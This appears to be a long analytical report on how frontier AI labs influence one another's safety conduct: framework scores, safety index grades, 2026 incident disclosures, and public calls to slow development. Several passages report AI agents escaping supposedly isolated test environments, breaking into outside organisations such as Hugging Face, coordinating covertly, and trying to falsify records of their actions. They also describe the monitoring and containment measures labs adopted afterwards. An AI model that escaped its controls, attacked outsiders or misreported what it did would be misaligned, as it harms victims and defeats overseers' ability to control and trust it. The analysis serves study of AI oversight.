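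The median framework scored 18 percent. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8. Scores were low partly because the standard was deliberately ambitious, so the differences between companies are more informative than the totals. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54 percent. On governance it would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20. Only G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, described a proper management committee for AI risk, and only Anthropic had an executive clearly dedicated to it. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

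If companies imitated one another, they copied the idea of having a framework, and its layout, much more than the demanding parts. One would expect this if leaders believed that a respectable lab has a framework but did not believe that anyone would penalise a weak one.

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a risk-management research group that helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score. They scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. A larger limitation is that they scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, although it promised in its framework to share test results.

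### The AI Safety Index in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling AI more capable than people. It also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

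Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. No company scored above a D+ on preparing for extreme risks from future AI. Five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Mistral AI still had none, two years after each promised one at Seoul.

The three sets of scores give this picture, with membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, as it stood at the end of 2024:

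| Company | Forum member | White House indicators met | Framework score, 2025 | Index grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | Yes | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Yes | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | No | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | No | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
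| Inflection | No | 37% | No framework | Not graded |
| G42 | No | Did not sign | 24% | Not graded |
| xAI | No | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Z.ai | No | Did not sign | No framework | D− |
| Mistral AI | No | Did not sign | No framework | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead on all three measures, so their position probably doesn't depend on one team's rubric. The order below them is less reliable. Meta ranked just above Google DeepMind in the framework scores, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent for their safety practices as a whole.

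The index came out twice in eight months. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the earlier edition, which covered eight companies. In the later edition, Meta rose from a D to a D+, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, and xAI fell from a D to an F. Some of these changes may come from the method, since the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, one on military use and one on major incidents. xAI had also stopped answering the questionnaire.

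Reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. One argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though the reviewers still gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework. The index contains no evidence that any company changed its conduct *because* Anthropic did. But anyone at a smaller lab who saw the Axios headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) learned that the leaders were backing away from their pledges, which could encourage imitation, as similar news did in the charity game.

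The index also measures opinions, such as whether a company's leaders endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute counts an endorsement in a company's favour, although no company had promised to sign. Peng Zhang of Z.ai was the only one of the nine chief executives to sign, and Z.ai has not published the framework it promised. His signature is some evidence of his views on how companies should act, but a poor guide to Z.ai's conduct.

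### Peer influence, deadlines and self-interest

Members of the Frontier Model Forum met an average of 74 percent of the White House indicators, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members discuss safety practices and publish joint guidance on frameworks, so each is more likely than an outsider to learn what the others do and expect. The members' higher average fits the idea that peers sustain compliance.

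The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments also did better than the eight that signed two months later, averaging 69 percent compared with 45 percent. This adds hardly any evidence, because six of the seven are forum members. The seventh, Inflection, met only 37 percent, but one company is too few to show whether signing early matters apart from membership.

Part of the forum's advantage comes from the scoring. Companies earn credit on two of the 30 indicators for exchanging information with one another, which is one of the forum's purposes. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and non-members shrinks from about 34 points to about 30. The members are also the companies with the most to gain from a reputation for safety and the most reason to publish reports on large models. Some of the other signatories hardly develop models at all, so a promise to protect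 model weights means little for them. Company size alone explains less, since Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, though it had only five months to act before the researchers' cut-off date.

The burst of frameworks around the Paris summit is even weaker evidence of imitation, because the companies had all accepted the same deadline and governments and journalists were going to check whether they met it. The earlier frameworks are more suggestive, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic before the Seoul deadline existed. But governments were already asking for more openness at the first AI safety summit, in November 2023.

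A deadline can influence companies through their expectations of others. A company might publish a framework because it believes governments think it should, or because it expects its rivals to publish and does not want to be the exception. But neither expectation was strong enough to move the six companies without frameworks. They suffered no obvious penalty, and at least two of them still had no framework long after most of the others had complied.

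Better data could separate these explanations:

- *Scores from before and after joining.* Researchers could apply the White House rubric to what Amazon and Meta had published by April 2024 and again a year later, and compare the change with that at similar companies outside the forum, such as Nvidia. King and Lenox used this approach on chemical companies. If forum members were already ahead when they joined, membership cannot explain their lead.
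- *Drafting records.* Internal emails and board papers would show when each company began writing its framework and what prompted it. If work started soon after a rival published, that would point to imitation. If it started soon after the Seoul pledge, that would point to the deadline.
- *Different deadlines.* When companies share one deadline, the number of rivals that have published rises as the date approaches, so the two influences look the same. If deadlines differed, researchers could see whether a company published early because a close competitor just had.
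- *Sales records.* If business customers ask for safety documents before they sign a contract, companies that depend on such customers should publish sooner, whatever their rivals do.

Only the drafting records would show directly what leaders were thinking, and companies are unlikely to release them. New laws will also make future publications harder to interpret. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, so a company that publishes one there may simply be obeying the law.

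### What rivals can see

Rivals have much the same difficulty as the scorers, because the practices that are easiest to observe are not the ones that matter most:

| What a rival would want to know | What it can usually see |
|---|---|
| Does the company have a safety framework? | The document and its revisions |
| Did it test a new model before release? | A report, if the company publishes one |
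| Did the testers try hard to bring out dangerous abilities? | The company's own description |
| Did anyone independent check the results? | Sometimes a name, but often not the terms of the work |
| Did staff use the model widely before outside testing finished? | Almost nothing |
| Could a spy steal the weights? | Almost nothing |

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that their official reports are true. Only OpenAI explained how its internal use of new models related to outside testing, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Outsiders cannot tell whether other labs do the same or better.

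Rivals know some things the public does not. Staff change jobs, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the forum to share information about flaws in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and worrying new capabilities. In February 2026 the forum reported that members had shared such information, but did not say which members or what kind. The agreement does not cover whether members are keeping their own safety promises.

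A lab therefore judges a rival by the part of its compliance that is visible and guesses the rest. The visible part is weaker evidence about the rest when careless companies display it too. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival protects its model weights well, and that every company with good protection publishes a safety framework. If only one in five companies with poor protection publishes one, seeing the rival's framework raises the lab's estimate to 83 percent. If nine in ten do, the estimate rises only to 53 percent. Publication therefore provides less reassurance about a company's other practices as it becomes normal or compulsory. King and Lenox suspected a similar effect in Responsible Care.

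Scoring also affects what companies spend money on, because a company that writes a clearer framework can raise its score and reassure its rivals, while one that spends the same money on security may get no credit for it. Stelling and colleagues warn that their own method could favour a company with detailed promises and poor follow-through over one that is careful but says little. Publishing scores may still be useful, because executives who want a better grade can see exactly what to add. The index also grades companies against a fixed standard instead of the average, so even the top-scoring company learns that it is doing badly. Good performers are therefore less likely to relax as the frugal households in San Marcos did. But a company can respond to any of these scores by improving only its documents.

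Every lab might then keep publishing frameworks because it sees the others doing so, while secretly cutting its security or shortening its tests because it assumes its rivals have done the same. The die-rolling experiment suggests that a lab that wants to save money may readily believe its rivals' hidden practices are weak. A rival that had kept its security strong could not easily correct the mistake, because describing its defences in detail could help someone get past them.

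## What incident disclosures tell rivals

Rivals sometimes learn about a lab's hidden practices when something goes wrong. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. When the companies explained what had happened, competitors learned things about the testing that no safety framework had revealed.

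Rivals learn from an incident disclosure that the company's safeguards failed, which lowers their expectations about how careful other labs are. They also learn that the company reported the failure, which may make them expect more candor from others. A rival's leaders might therefore spend less on containing their own tests, because they think even the leading companies do it badly, yet become more willing to report an accident.

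The accidents happened during tests for dangerous hacking ability, so the disclosures confirmed that these companies do run such tests, as they promised the White House, but also revealed how loosely they supervised them. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs but not in the tests that went wrong. A lab that supervised all its tests would have learned that it was doing more than a leading competitor, and might have relaxed like the frugal households in San Marcos. But OpenAI also announced stricter rules in the same document, which gave rivals a higher standard to compare themselves with.

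### How each incident became public

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were the attackers, and said so publicly on 21 July. The disclosure was quick, but Hugging Face was already investigating, so OpenAI probably could not have kept the secret for long. OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance in late May, when one of its teams noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. It later said that some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

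OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days without pay. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they agreed to state whether it had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and reported that it had not. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. Rivals therefore got a fairly trustworthy account of what the agents did, but had to rely on OpenAI's own account of how its managers responded.

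Anthropic says OpenAI's admission prompted it to search its own records, which it began doing two days later, on 23 July. It found signs of trouble that day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, and it published them on 30 July. The two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing, so Anthropic was under less immediate pressure than OpenAI. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company praised OpenAI for reporting, urged other labs to search their records too, and listed several reasons for considering its own incidents less worrying than OpenAI's.

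The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had an incident on 28 July. It stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert and published an account on 4 August. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered this risk quickly enough as models improved. AISI has no model to sell, so its openness is little evidence that competing labs are candid. But its report showed labs that someone else might publish their models' misbehaviour.

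On 5 August, a Meta spokesperson also confirmed an incident. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes the spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an outside testing company. Meta did not name the model, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.1, based on another outlet's reporting. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May.

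| Who disclosed | When it learned of the incident | When it told the public | Main outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 July | 21 July | The victim had announced the break-in |
| Anthropic | 23–24 July | 30 July | OpenAI had just admitted a similar incident |
| UK AISI | 28 July | 4 August | GitHub and other affected parties needed a warning |
| Meta | Late July, if not earlier | 5 August | Anthropic had disclosed the same fault at the same testing company |
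| Google | Late July, if not earlier | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* had found out |

Meta's and Google's incidents are the most useful to compare because both arose from the same problem at Irregular, a testing company. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant labs in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Meta therefore took a week or two to tell the public, while Google took about seven weeks, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents by then.

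### Deciding what counts as an incident

Google said it had not disclosed the incidents because it did not consider them misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reports by The Verge and *The Wall Street Journal*, Google called the episode "mistaken identity". The model treated the websites as part of the exercise and stopped when it detected that they were not. Google did contact the affected companies.

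Bicchieri's first condition for a social norm is that people know the rule and know it applies to their situation. Google could sincerely accept a rule that labs should report misalignment and still think it had nothing to report. A disclosure norm is weak if each company can decide what it covers.

Anthropic's experience shows why this classification is unreliable in the first few weeks. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a longer study, it withdrew that judgment and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. If Anthropic had reported only the incidents it first considered misalignment, it might have reported none of them.

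Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,006 test runs, missed an incident. While assembling records for an independent investigation by METR, the company found more runs with internet access, including one from January 2026 that involved a fourth break-in. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. A rival that honestly reports finding no incidents may therefore have missed one. The discovery also suggests that companies search more thoroughly when they know an outsider will examine the same files, although Anthropic might eventually have found the fourth break-in without METR.

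### Turning one company's failure into a shared rule

In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He accepted that the damage had been small, but argued that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He also warned against dismissing the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

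Amodei was trying to change what rivals concluded from the failure. His statement rules out two excuses a lab could have made. One was that OpenAI was unusually careless, so the lab's own tests needed no attention. The other was that everyone was careless, so nobody could fairly expect the lab to do better. The statement resembles the nuclear executive's remark that every plant owner was a hostage of all the others. It is a considerable change from Anthropic's July post, which stressed how Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's.

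Amodei's statement gives other labs some reason to think a leading competitor expects them to respond. OpenAI had already written in August that the risks would need the attention of the whole industry, so at least two major labs had publicly expressed similar views. But an expectation that labs will respond would not sustain a norm unless labs also believed others were responding, and Amodei could not punish a lab that ignored him. Leaders who distrust Anthropic could also suspect him of wanting competitors to slow down, though he applied the demand to his own company too.

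It is also unclear what acting as if the incident had happened would involve. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It also began requiring monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in this training or in tests. For the most severe alerts, it told staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A lab that took Amodei literally might do all of this, while another could search its old records for a week and claim that was enough.

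Anthropic added live monitors that can block dangerous actions, hardened its training and testing environments, and set requirements for outside companies that run its unreleased models. But it had described these efforts on 31 August, before the essay appeared, so Amodei was partly asking others to catch up with work Anthropic had already begun. The essay did not prompt the disclosures either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their incidents by early August, and Google confirmed its own only after a newspaper had found out.

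### Whether it pays to report first

Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company r, in bad publicity, investigations and perhaps fines. If it keeps quiet, someone else exposes it with probability q, and it then pays a larger cost c because it also looks dishonest. Reporting is cheaper when

r < qc.

If r is 2 and c is 6, the company should report when the chance of exposure is above one third. For OpenAI in July, that chance was probably close to one. The chance was lower for Anthropic, but Irregular had run the tests and could have discovered the problem itself.

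Each disclosure changes this calculation for companies that have not yet reported. Journalists and testing companies look harder for similar cases, which raises q. The next company to report also attracts less attention than the first, which lowers r. After Anthropic had named Irregular, Irregular's other clients with the same problem could expect questions. Meta might therefore have disclosed six days later because it expected exposure, without believing that its peers wanted candour or were owed it.

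Companies that report may get some credit. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. But the reports also drew criticism. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the companies were moving too fast to do things well. Two days after Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned in a letter whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

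European regulators may impose a much larger cost. The European Commission's AI Office, which gained enforcement powers in August, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. It did so after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The Commission might not succeed, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

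Anthropic's case is the more discouraging of the two for other labs, because Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed. If the Commission fines Anthropic but not companies that waited longer, a lab that finds an incident next year will have a good reason to keep quiet. Regulators could counter this by reducing penalties for companies that report promptly and increasing them for companies that conceal, which would lower r and raise c. But promising immunity would be risky, because a company that faced no penalty for incidents it reported would have less reason to prevent them.

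Labs can also stay silent more easily when other labs do. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a particular rival has had a serious incident. If labs report only one in ten such incidents, hearing nothing lowers that estimate only slightly, to 57 percent. If they report eight in ten, it falls to 23 percent. Once reporting is common, a careful lab benefits from having no incidents to report, because others can believe that it had none. Until then, a lab that reports an incident may look worse than one that never searched its records.

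### What the law requires companies to report

Legal duties could solve the problem of going first, since a company that must report does not volunteer for criticism. The main rules differ in what they cover:

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as those leading to death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
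| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Illegal content or misuse of a model | Promptly | The competent authorities |

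The Chinese measures listed in Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) mainly cover what users do with a model and what it produces, so they fit poorly with an agent that attacks outsiders during a company's own tests. The European and Californian definitions come closer, but they concentrate on serious harm, and nobody is known to have been physically injured in the 2026 incidents. California also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. OpenAI's agents might qualify because they tried to falsify records of what they had done, but a model that broke into the wrong company's website by mistake probably would not.

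Rivals may also learn nothing from a report to a regulator. California exempts these reports from its public records law. In September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about an earlier incident in May, when thousands of agents allegedly took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Unless someone makes such a report public, competitors cannot learn from it or adjust their expectations of OpenAI's candour. Confidentiality can make reports franker, as it did at INPO, but INPO still showed every chief executive the grades. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that Hugging Face called for more openness than these laws provide, including mandatory disclosure of records of what agents do.

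### Other explanations for the caution that followed

The best evidence that one disclosure influenced a rival is Anthropic's statement that OpenAI's admission prompted its own review. The dates are consistent with this, and Anthropic had little reason to credit a competitor. But the statement is evidence only that the admission led Anthropic to look for problems and report them. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests after finding problems in its own records, and it might have done the same if it had found them by chance.

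The later disclosures were related. ComplexDiscovery points out that Irregular ran the test environments in Anthropic's and Meta's cases and in a separate OpenAI case reported on 4 August, and Google's incidents involved the same company. Once Irregular knew about the fault and told its clients, several disclosures could have followed even if no lab cared what the others did. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. Because the later ones share a cause, they are weaker evidence of a pattern than the same number of unrelated disclosures would be.

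OpenAI and Anthropic also had several reasons at once to become more careful. Each had just had a serious incident. OpenAI attributed its stricter safeguards partly to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, and the AI Office's new powers took effect in the same weeks. The record also leaves out any company that found an incident and successfully hid it, so the known cases may make labs look more candid than they are. Better evidence would come from a lab that had no incident, used different testing companies and still tightened its own tests soon after a rival's report, especially if its internal records gave that report as the reason.

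## The calls to slow down in 2026 and what rivals did next

Between July and November 2026, employees and then chief executives of the leading labs said publicly that AI development should slow down, or that the world should at least be able to slow it. If labs race mainly because each thinks its rivals want to race, this much open agreement should have changed what they did. The months that followed are the closest thing so far to a test of that idea, but the test was uncontrolled, because the labs were also dealing with the summer's break-ins, American politicians were campaigning in the midterms, and Anthropic was preparing to go public.

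### What labs were already doing

In early June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, had to set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Neither company offered to slow down by itself.

By early September both OpenAI and Anthropic had become more cautious for reasons of their own. OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks in late July after finding that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI cited that incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, along with early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, according to Fortune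 (2026).

The day before Amodei's September essay, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also told his staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. That shortage could also explain a slowdown at OpenAI in the autumn, so a slowdown would be weak evidence that the public calls had worked.

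### What 1,171 employees made public

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They warned that AI might soon accelerate its own progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

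The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A private survey could have shown each lab's leaders that researchers elsewhere were worried. The public list of names also showed them that their rivals had seen the same evidence, which matters when each lab's choice depends on what it thinks the others expect. An opinion poll had this effect in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, and five of six groups then abandoned a norm that no longer suited them.

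That poll, however, dealt directly with the choice the students faced. The employees endorsed a much weaker claim, that the world may need the option to buy time and that governments should help create that option. An executive could sign this and still think it was too early to slow down. The signatories also pointed out that competitors were under pressure to continue. Their statement probably strengthened labs' beliefs about what people at rival companies approve of, but it gave labs no reason to expect those companies to act on that approval.

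Schulman saw this gap. He added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. First, every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those countries' governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. The second step needed the whole industry to take part, and some kinds of coordination also needed government help because of legal obstacles.

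According to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed working through.

Musk's reply was the most informative because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. Altman's was less surprising because *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had described his company's position three days earlier. By the time Hassabis replied, the heads of three competing labs had spoken, and his silence might have looked like dissent. The later endorsements are therefore weaker evidence of private conviction than if all four men had written independently. But they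 do suggest that lab leaders respond to one another quickly when they give up little by doing so.

None of the three replies included a date, a delay or a limit on computing power. Altman did announce one sacrifice that weekend, saying that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He also acknowledged that the shift towards safety would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). But a company can have many reasons for staying private, and staying private does not slow the development of its models.

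Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules that favour established companies) or an "election-season psyop".

His dare added a penalty that the endorsements lacked, since a lab that now raced ahead would look dishonest. But the dare is an unfair test of sincerity, because a lab's leaders could sincerely want a *joint* slowdown and still refuse to risk holding back alone. In the assurance game described earlier, a lab gets 4 if both hold back and 0 if it holds back alone.

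### OpenAI stops training and holds back a model

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that an agent had again escaped a supposedly closed test environment five days earlier, this time to send questions to a public chatbot. It said it was pausing the training of its most advanced models, for the second time in less than three months (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). In October it described its repairs and the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, without internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

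The halt therefore lasted 11 days at most, slightly less than the one in July. OpenAI responded to an escape in much the same way before and after its rivals publicly agreed to slow down. In September its new controls had just failed, which was sufficient reason to stop whatever its competitors thought, so the similar halt does not necessarily show greater caution, even if the September escape was far less serious.

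On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

This decision is better evidence of restraint than the training halt, because OpenAI gave up sales of a nearly finished product and no outside victim had forced it to act. The sacrifice was short, however, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. OpenAI also announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Rivals learned that OpenAI would postpone a model that failed its own tests, but not whether their restraint alone would lead it to postpone one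 that passed.

### A "morally binding" accord

At that meeting, on 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers of protection for frontier models: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

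The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Newsweek objected that morality is a poor way to regulate such a dangerous technology, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

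The four layers all concern how companies supervise their models, so a lab could adopt all four and still develop AI faster than before. In Bicchieri's terms, "morally binding" describes a normative expectation without sanctions, which gives a company little commercial reason to comply. The threat of legislation gives it a stronger one, and the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

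The accord did widen the public agreement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not appear in Berkowitz's timeline for 12 September, but at the White House he described the layers of auditing the companies had accepted and stressed the need for public confidence. Rivals could also eventually learn something about one another's conduct from independent audits. The chemical industry's experience suggests this would depend on whether auditors measured results or only confirmed that each company had a system.

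### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to projects such as alignment. Its existing products were unaffected.

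After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic introduced the same division into its safety policy in February, separating a modest plan for itself from a stricter recommendation for the industry.

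Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated how much difference these measures would make. Their median estimate was that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low but considers the waiting period more useful, provided that it stays in force as AI takes over research:

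| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

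In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things. Customers may have to wait six weeks longer for Anthropic's next model, which could cost the company a lot of money. But its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the model they start training in January may be better than the one they would have started in November. If Lifland is right, Anthropic has given up much less than six weeks of its technical lead. His estimate covers only the pretraining delay, however, and moving 100 people away from capabilities research could slow the company further.

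The size of the sacrifice affects what rivals should conclude from a delay. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Anthropic will hold back in the long run, and will hold back too only if it is at least two-thirds sure. Suppose also that a company that intended to hold back would announce such a delay 90 percent of the time. If the delay requires so little sacrifice that a company secretly intending to race would announce it 60 percent of the time, the rival's confidence rises only to 60 percent and it keeps racing. If the delay requires enough sacrifice that such a company would announce it only 30 percent of the time, the rival's confidence rises to 75 percent and it holds back.

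### How rivals responded

OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, later the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, while calling it imperative to continue building smarter AI. Lotz's account of the two essays mentions OpenAI's September halt but no new delay to match Anthropic's.

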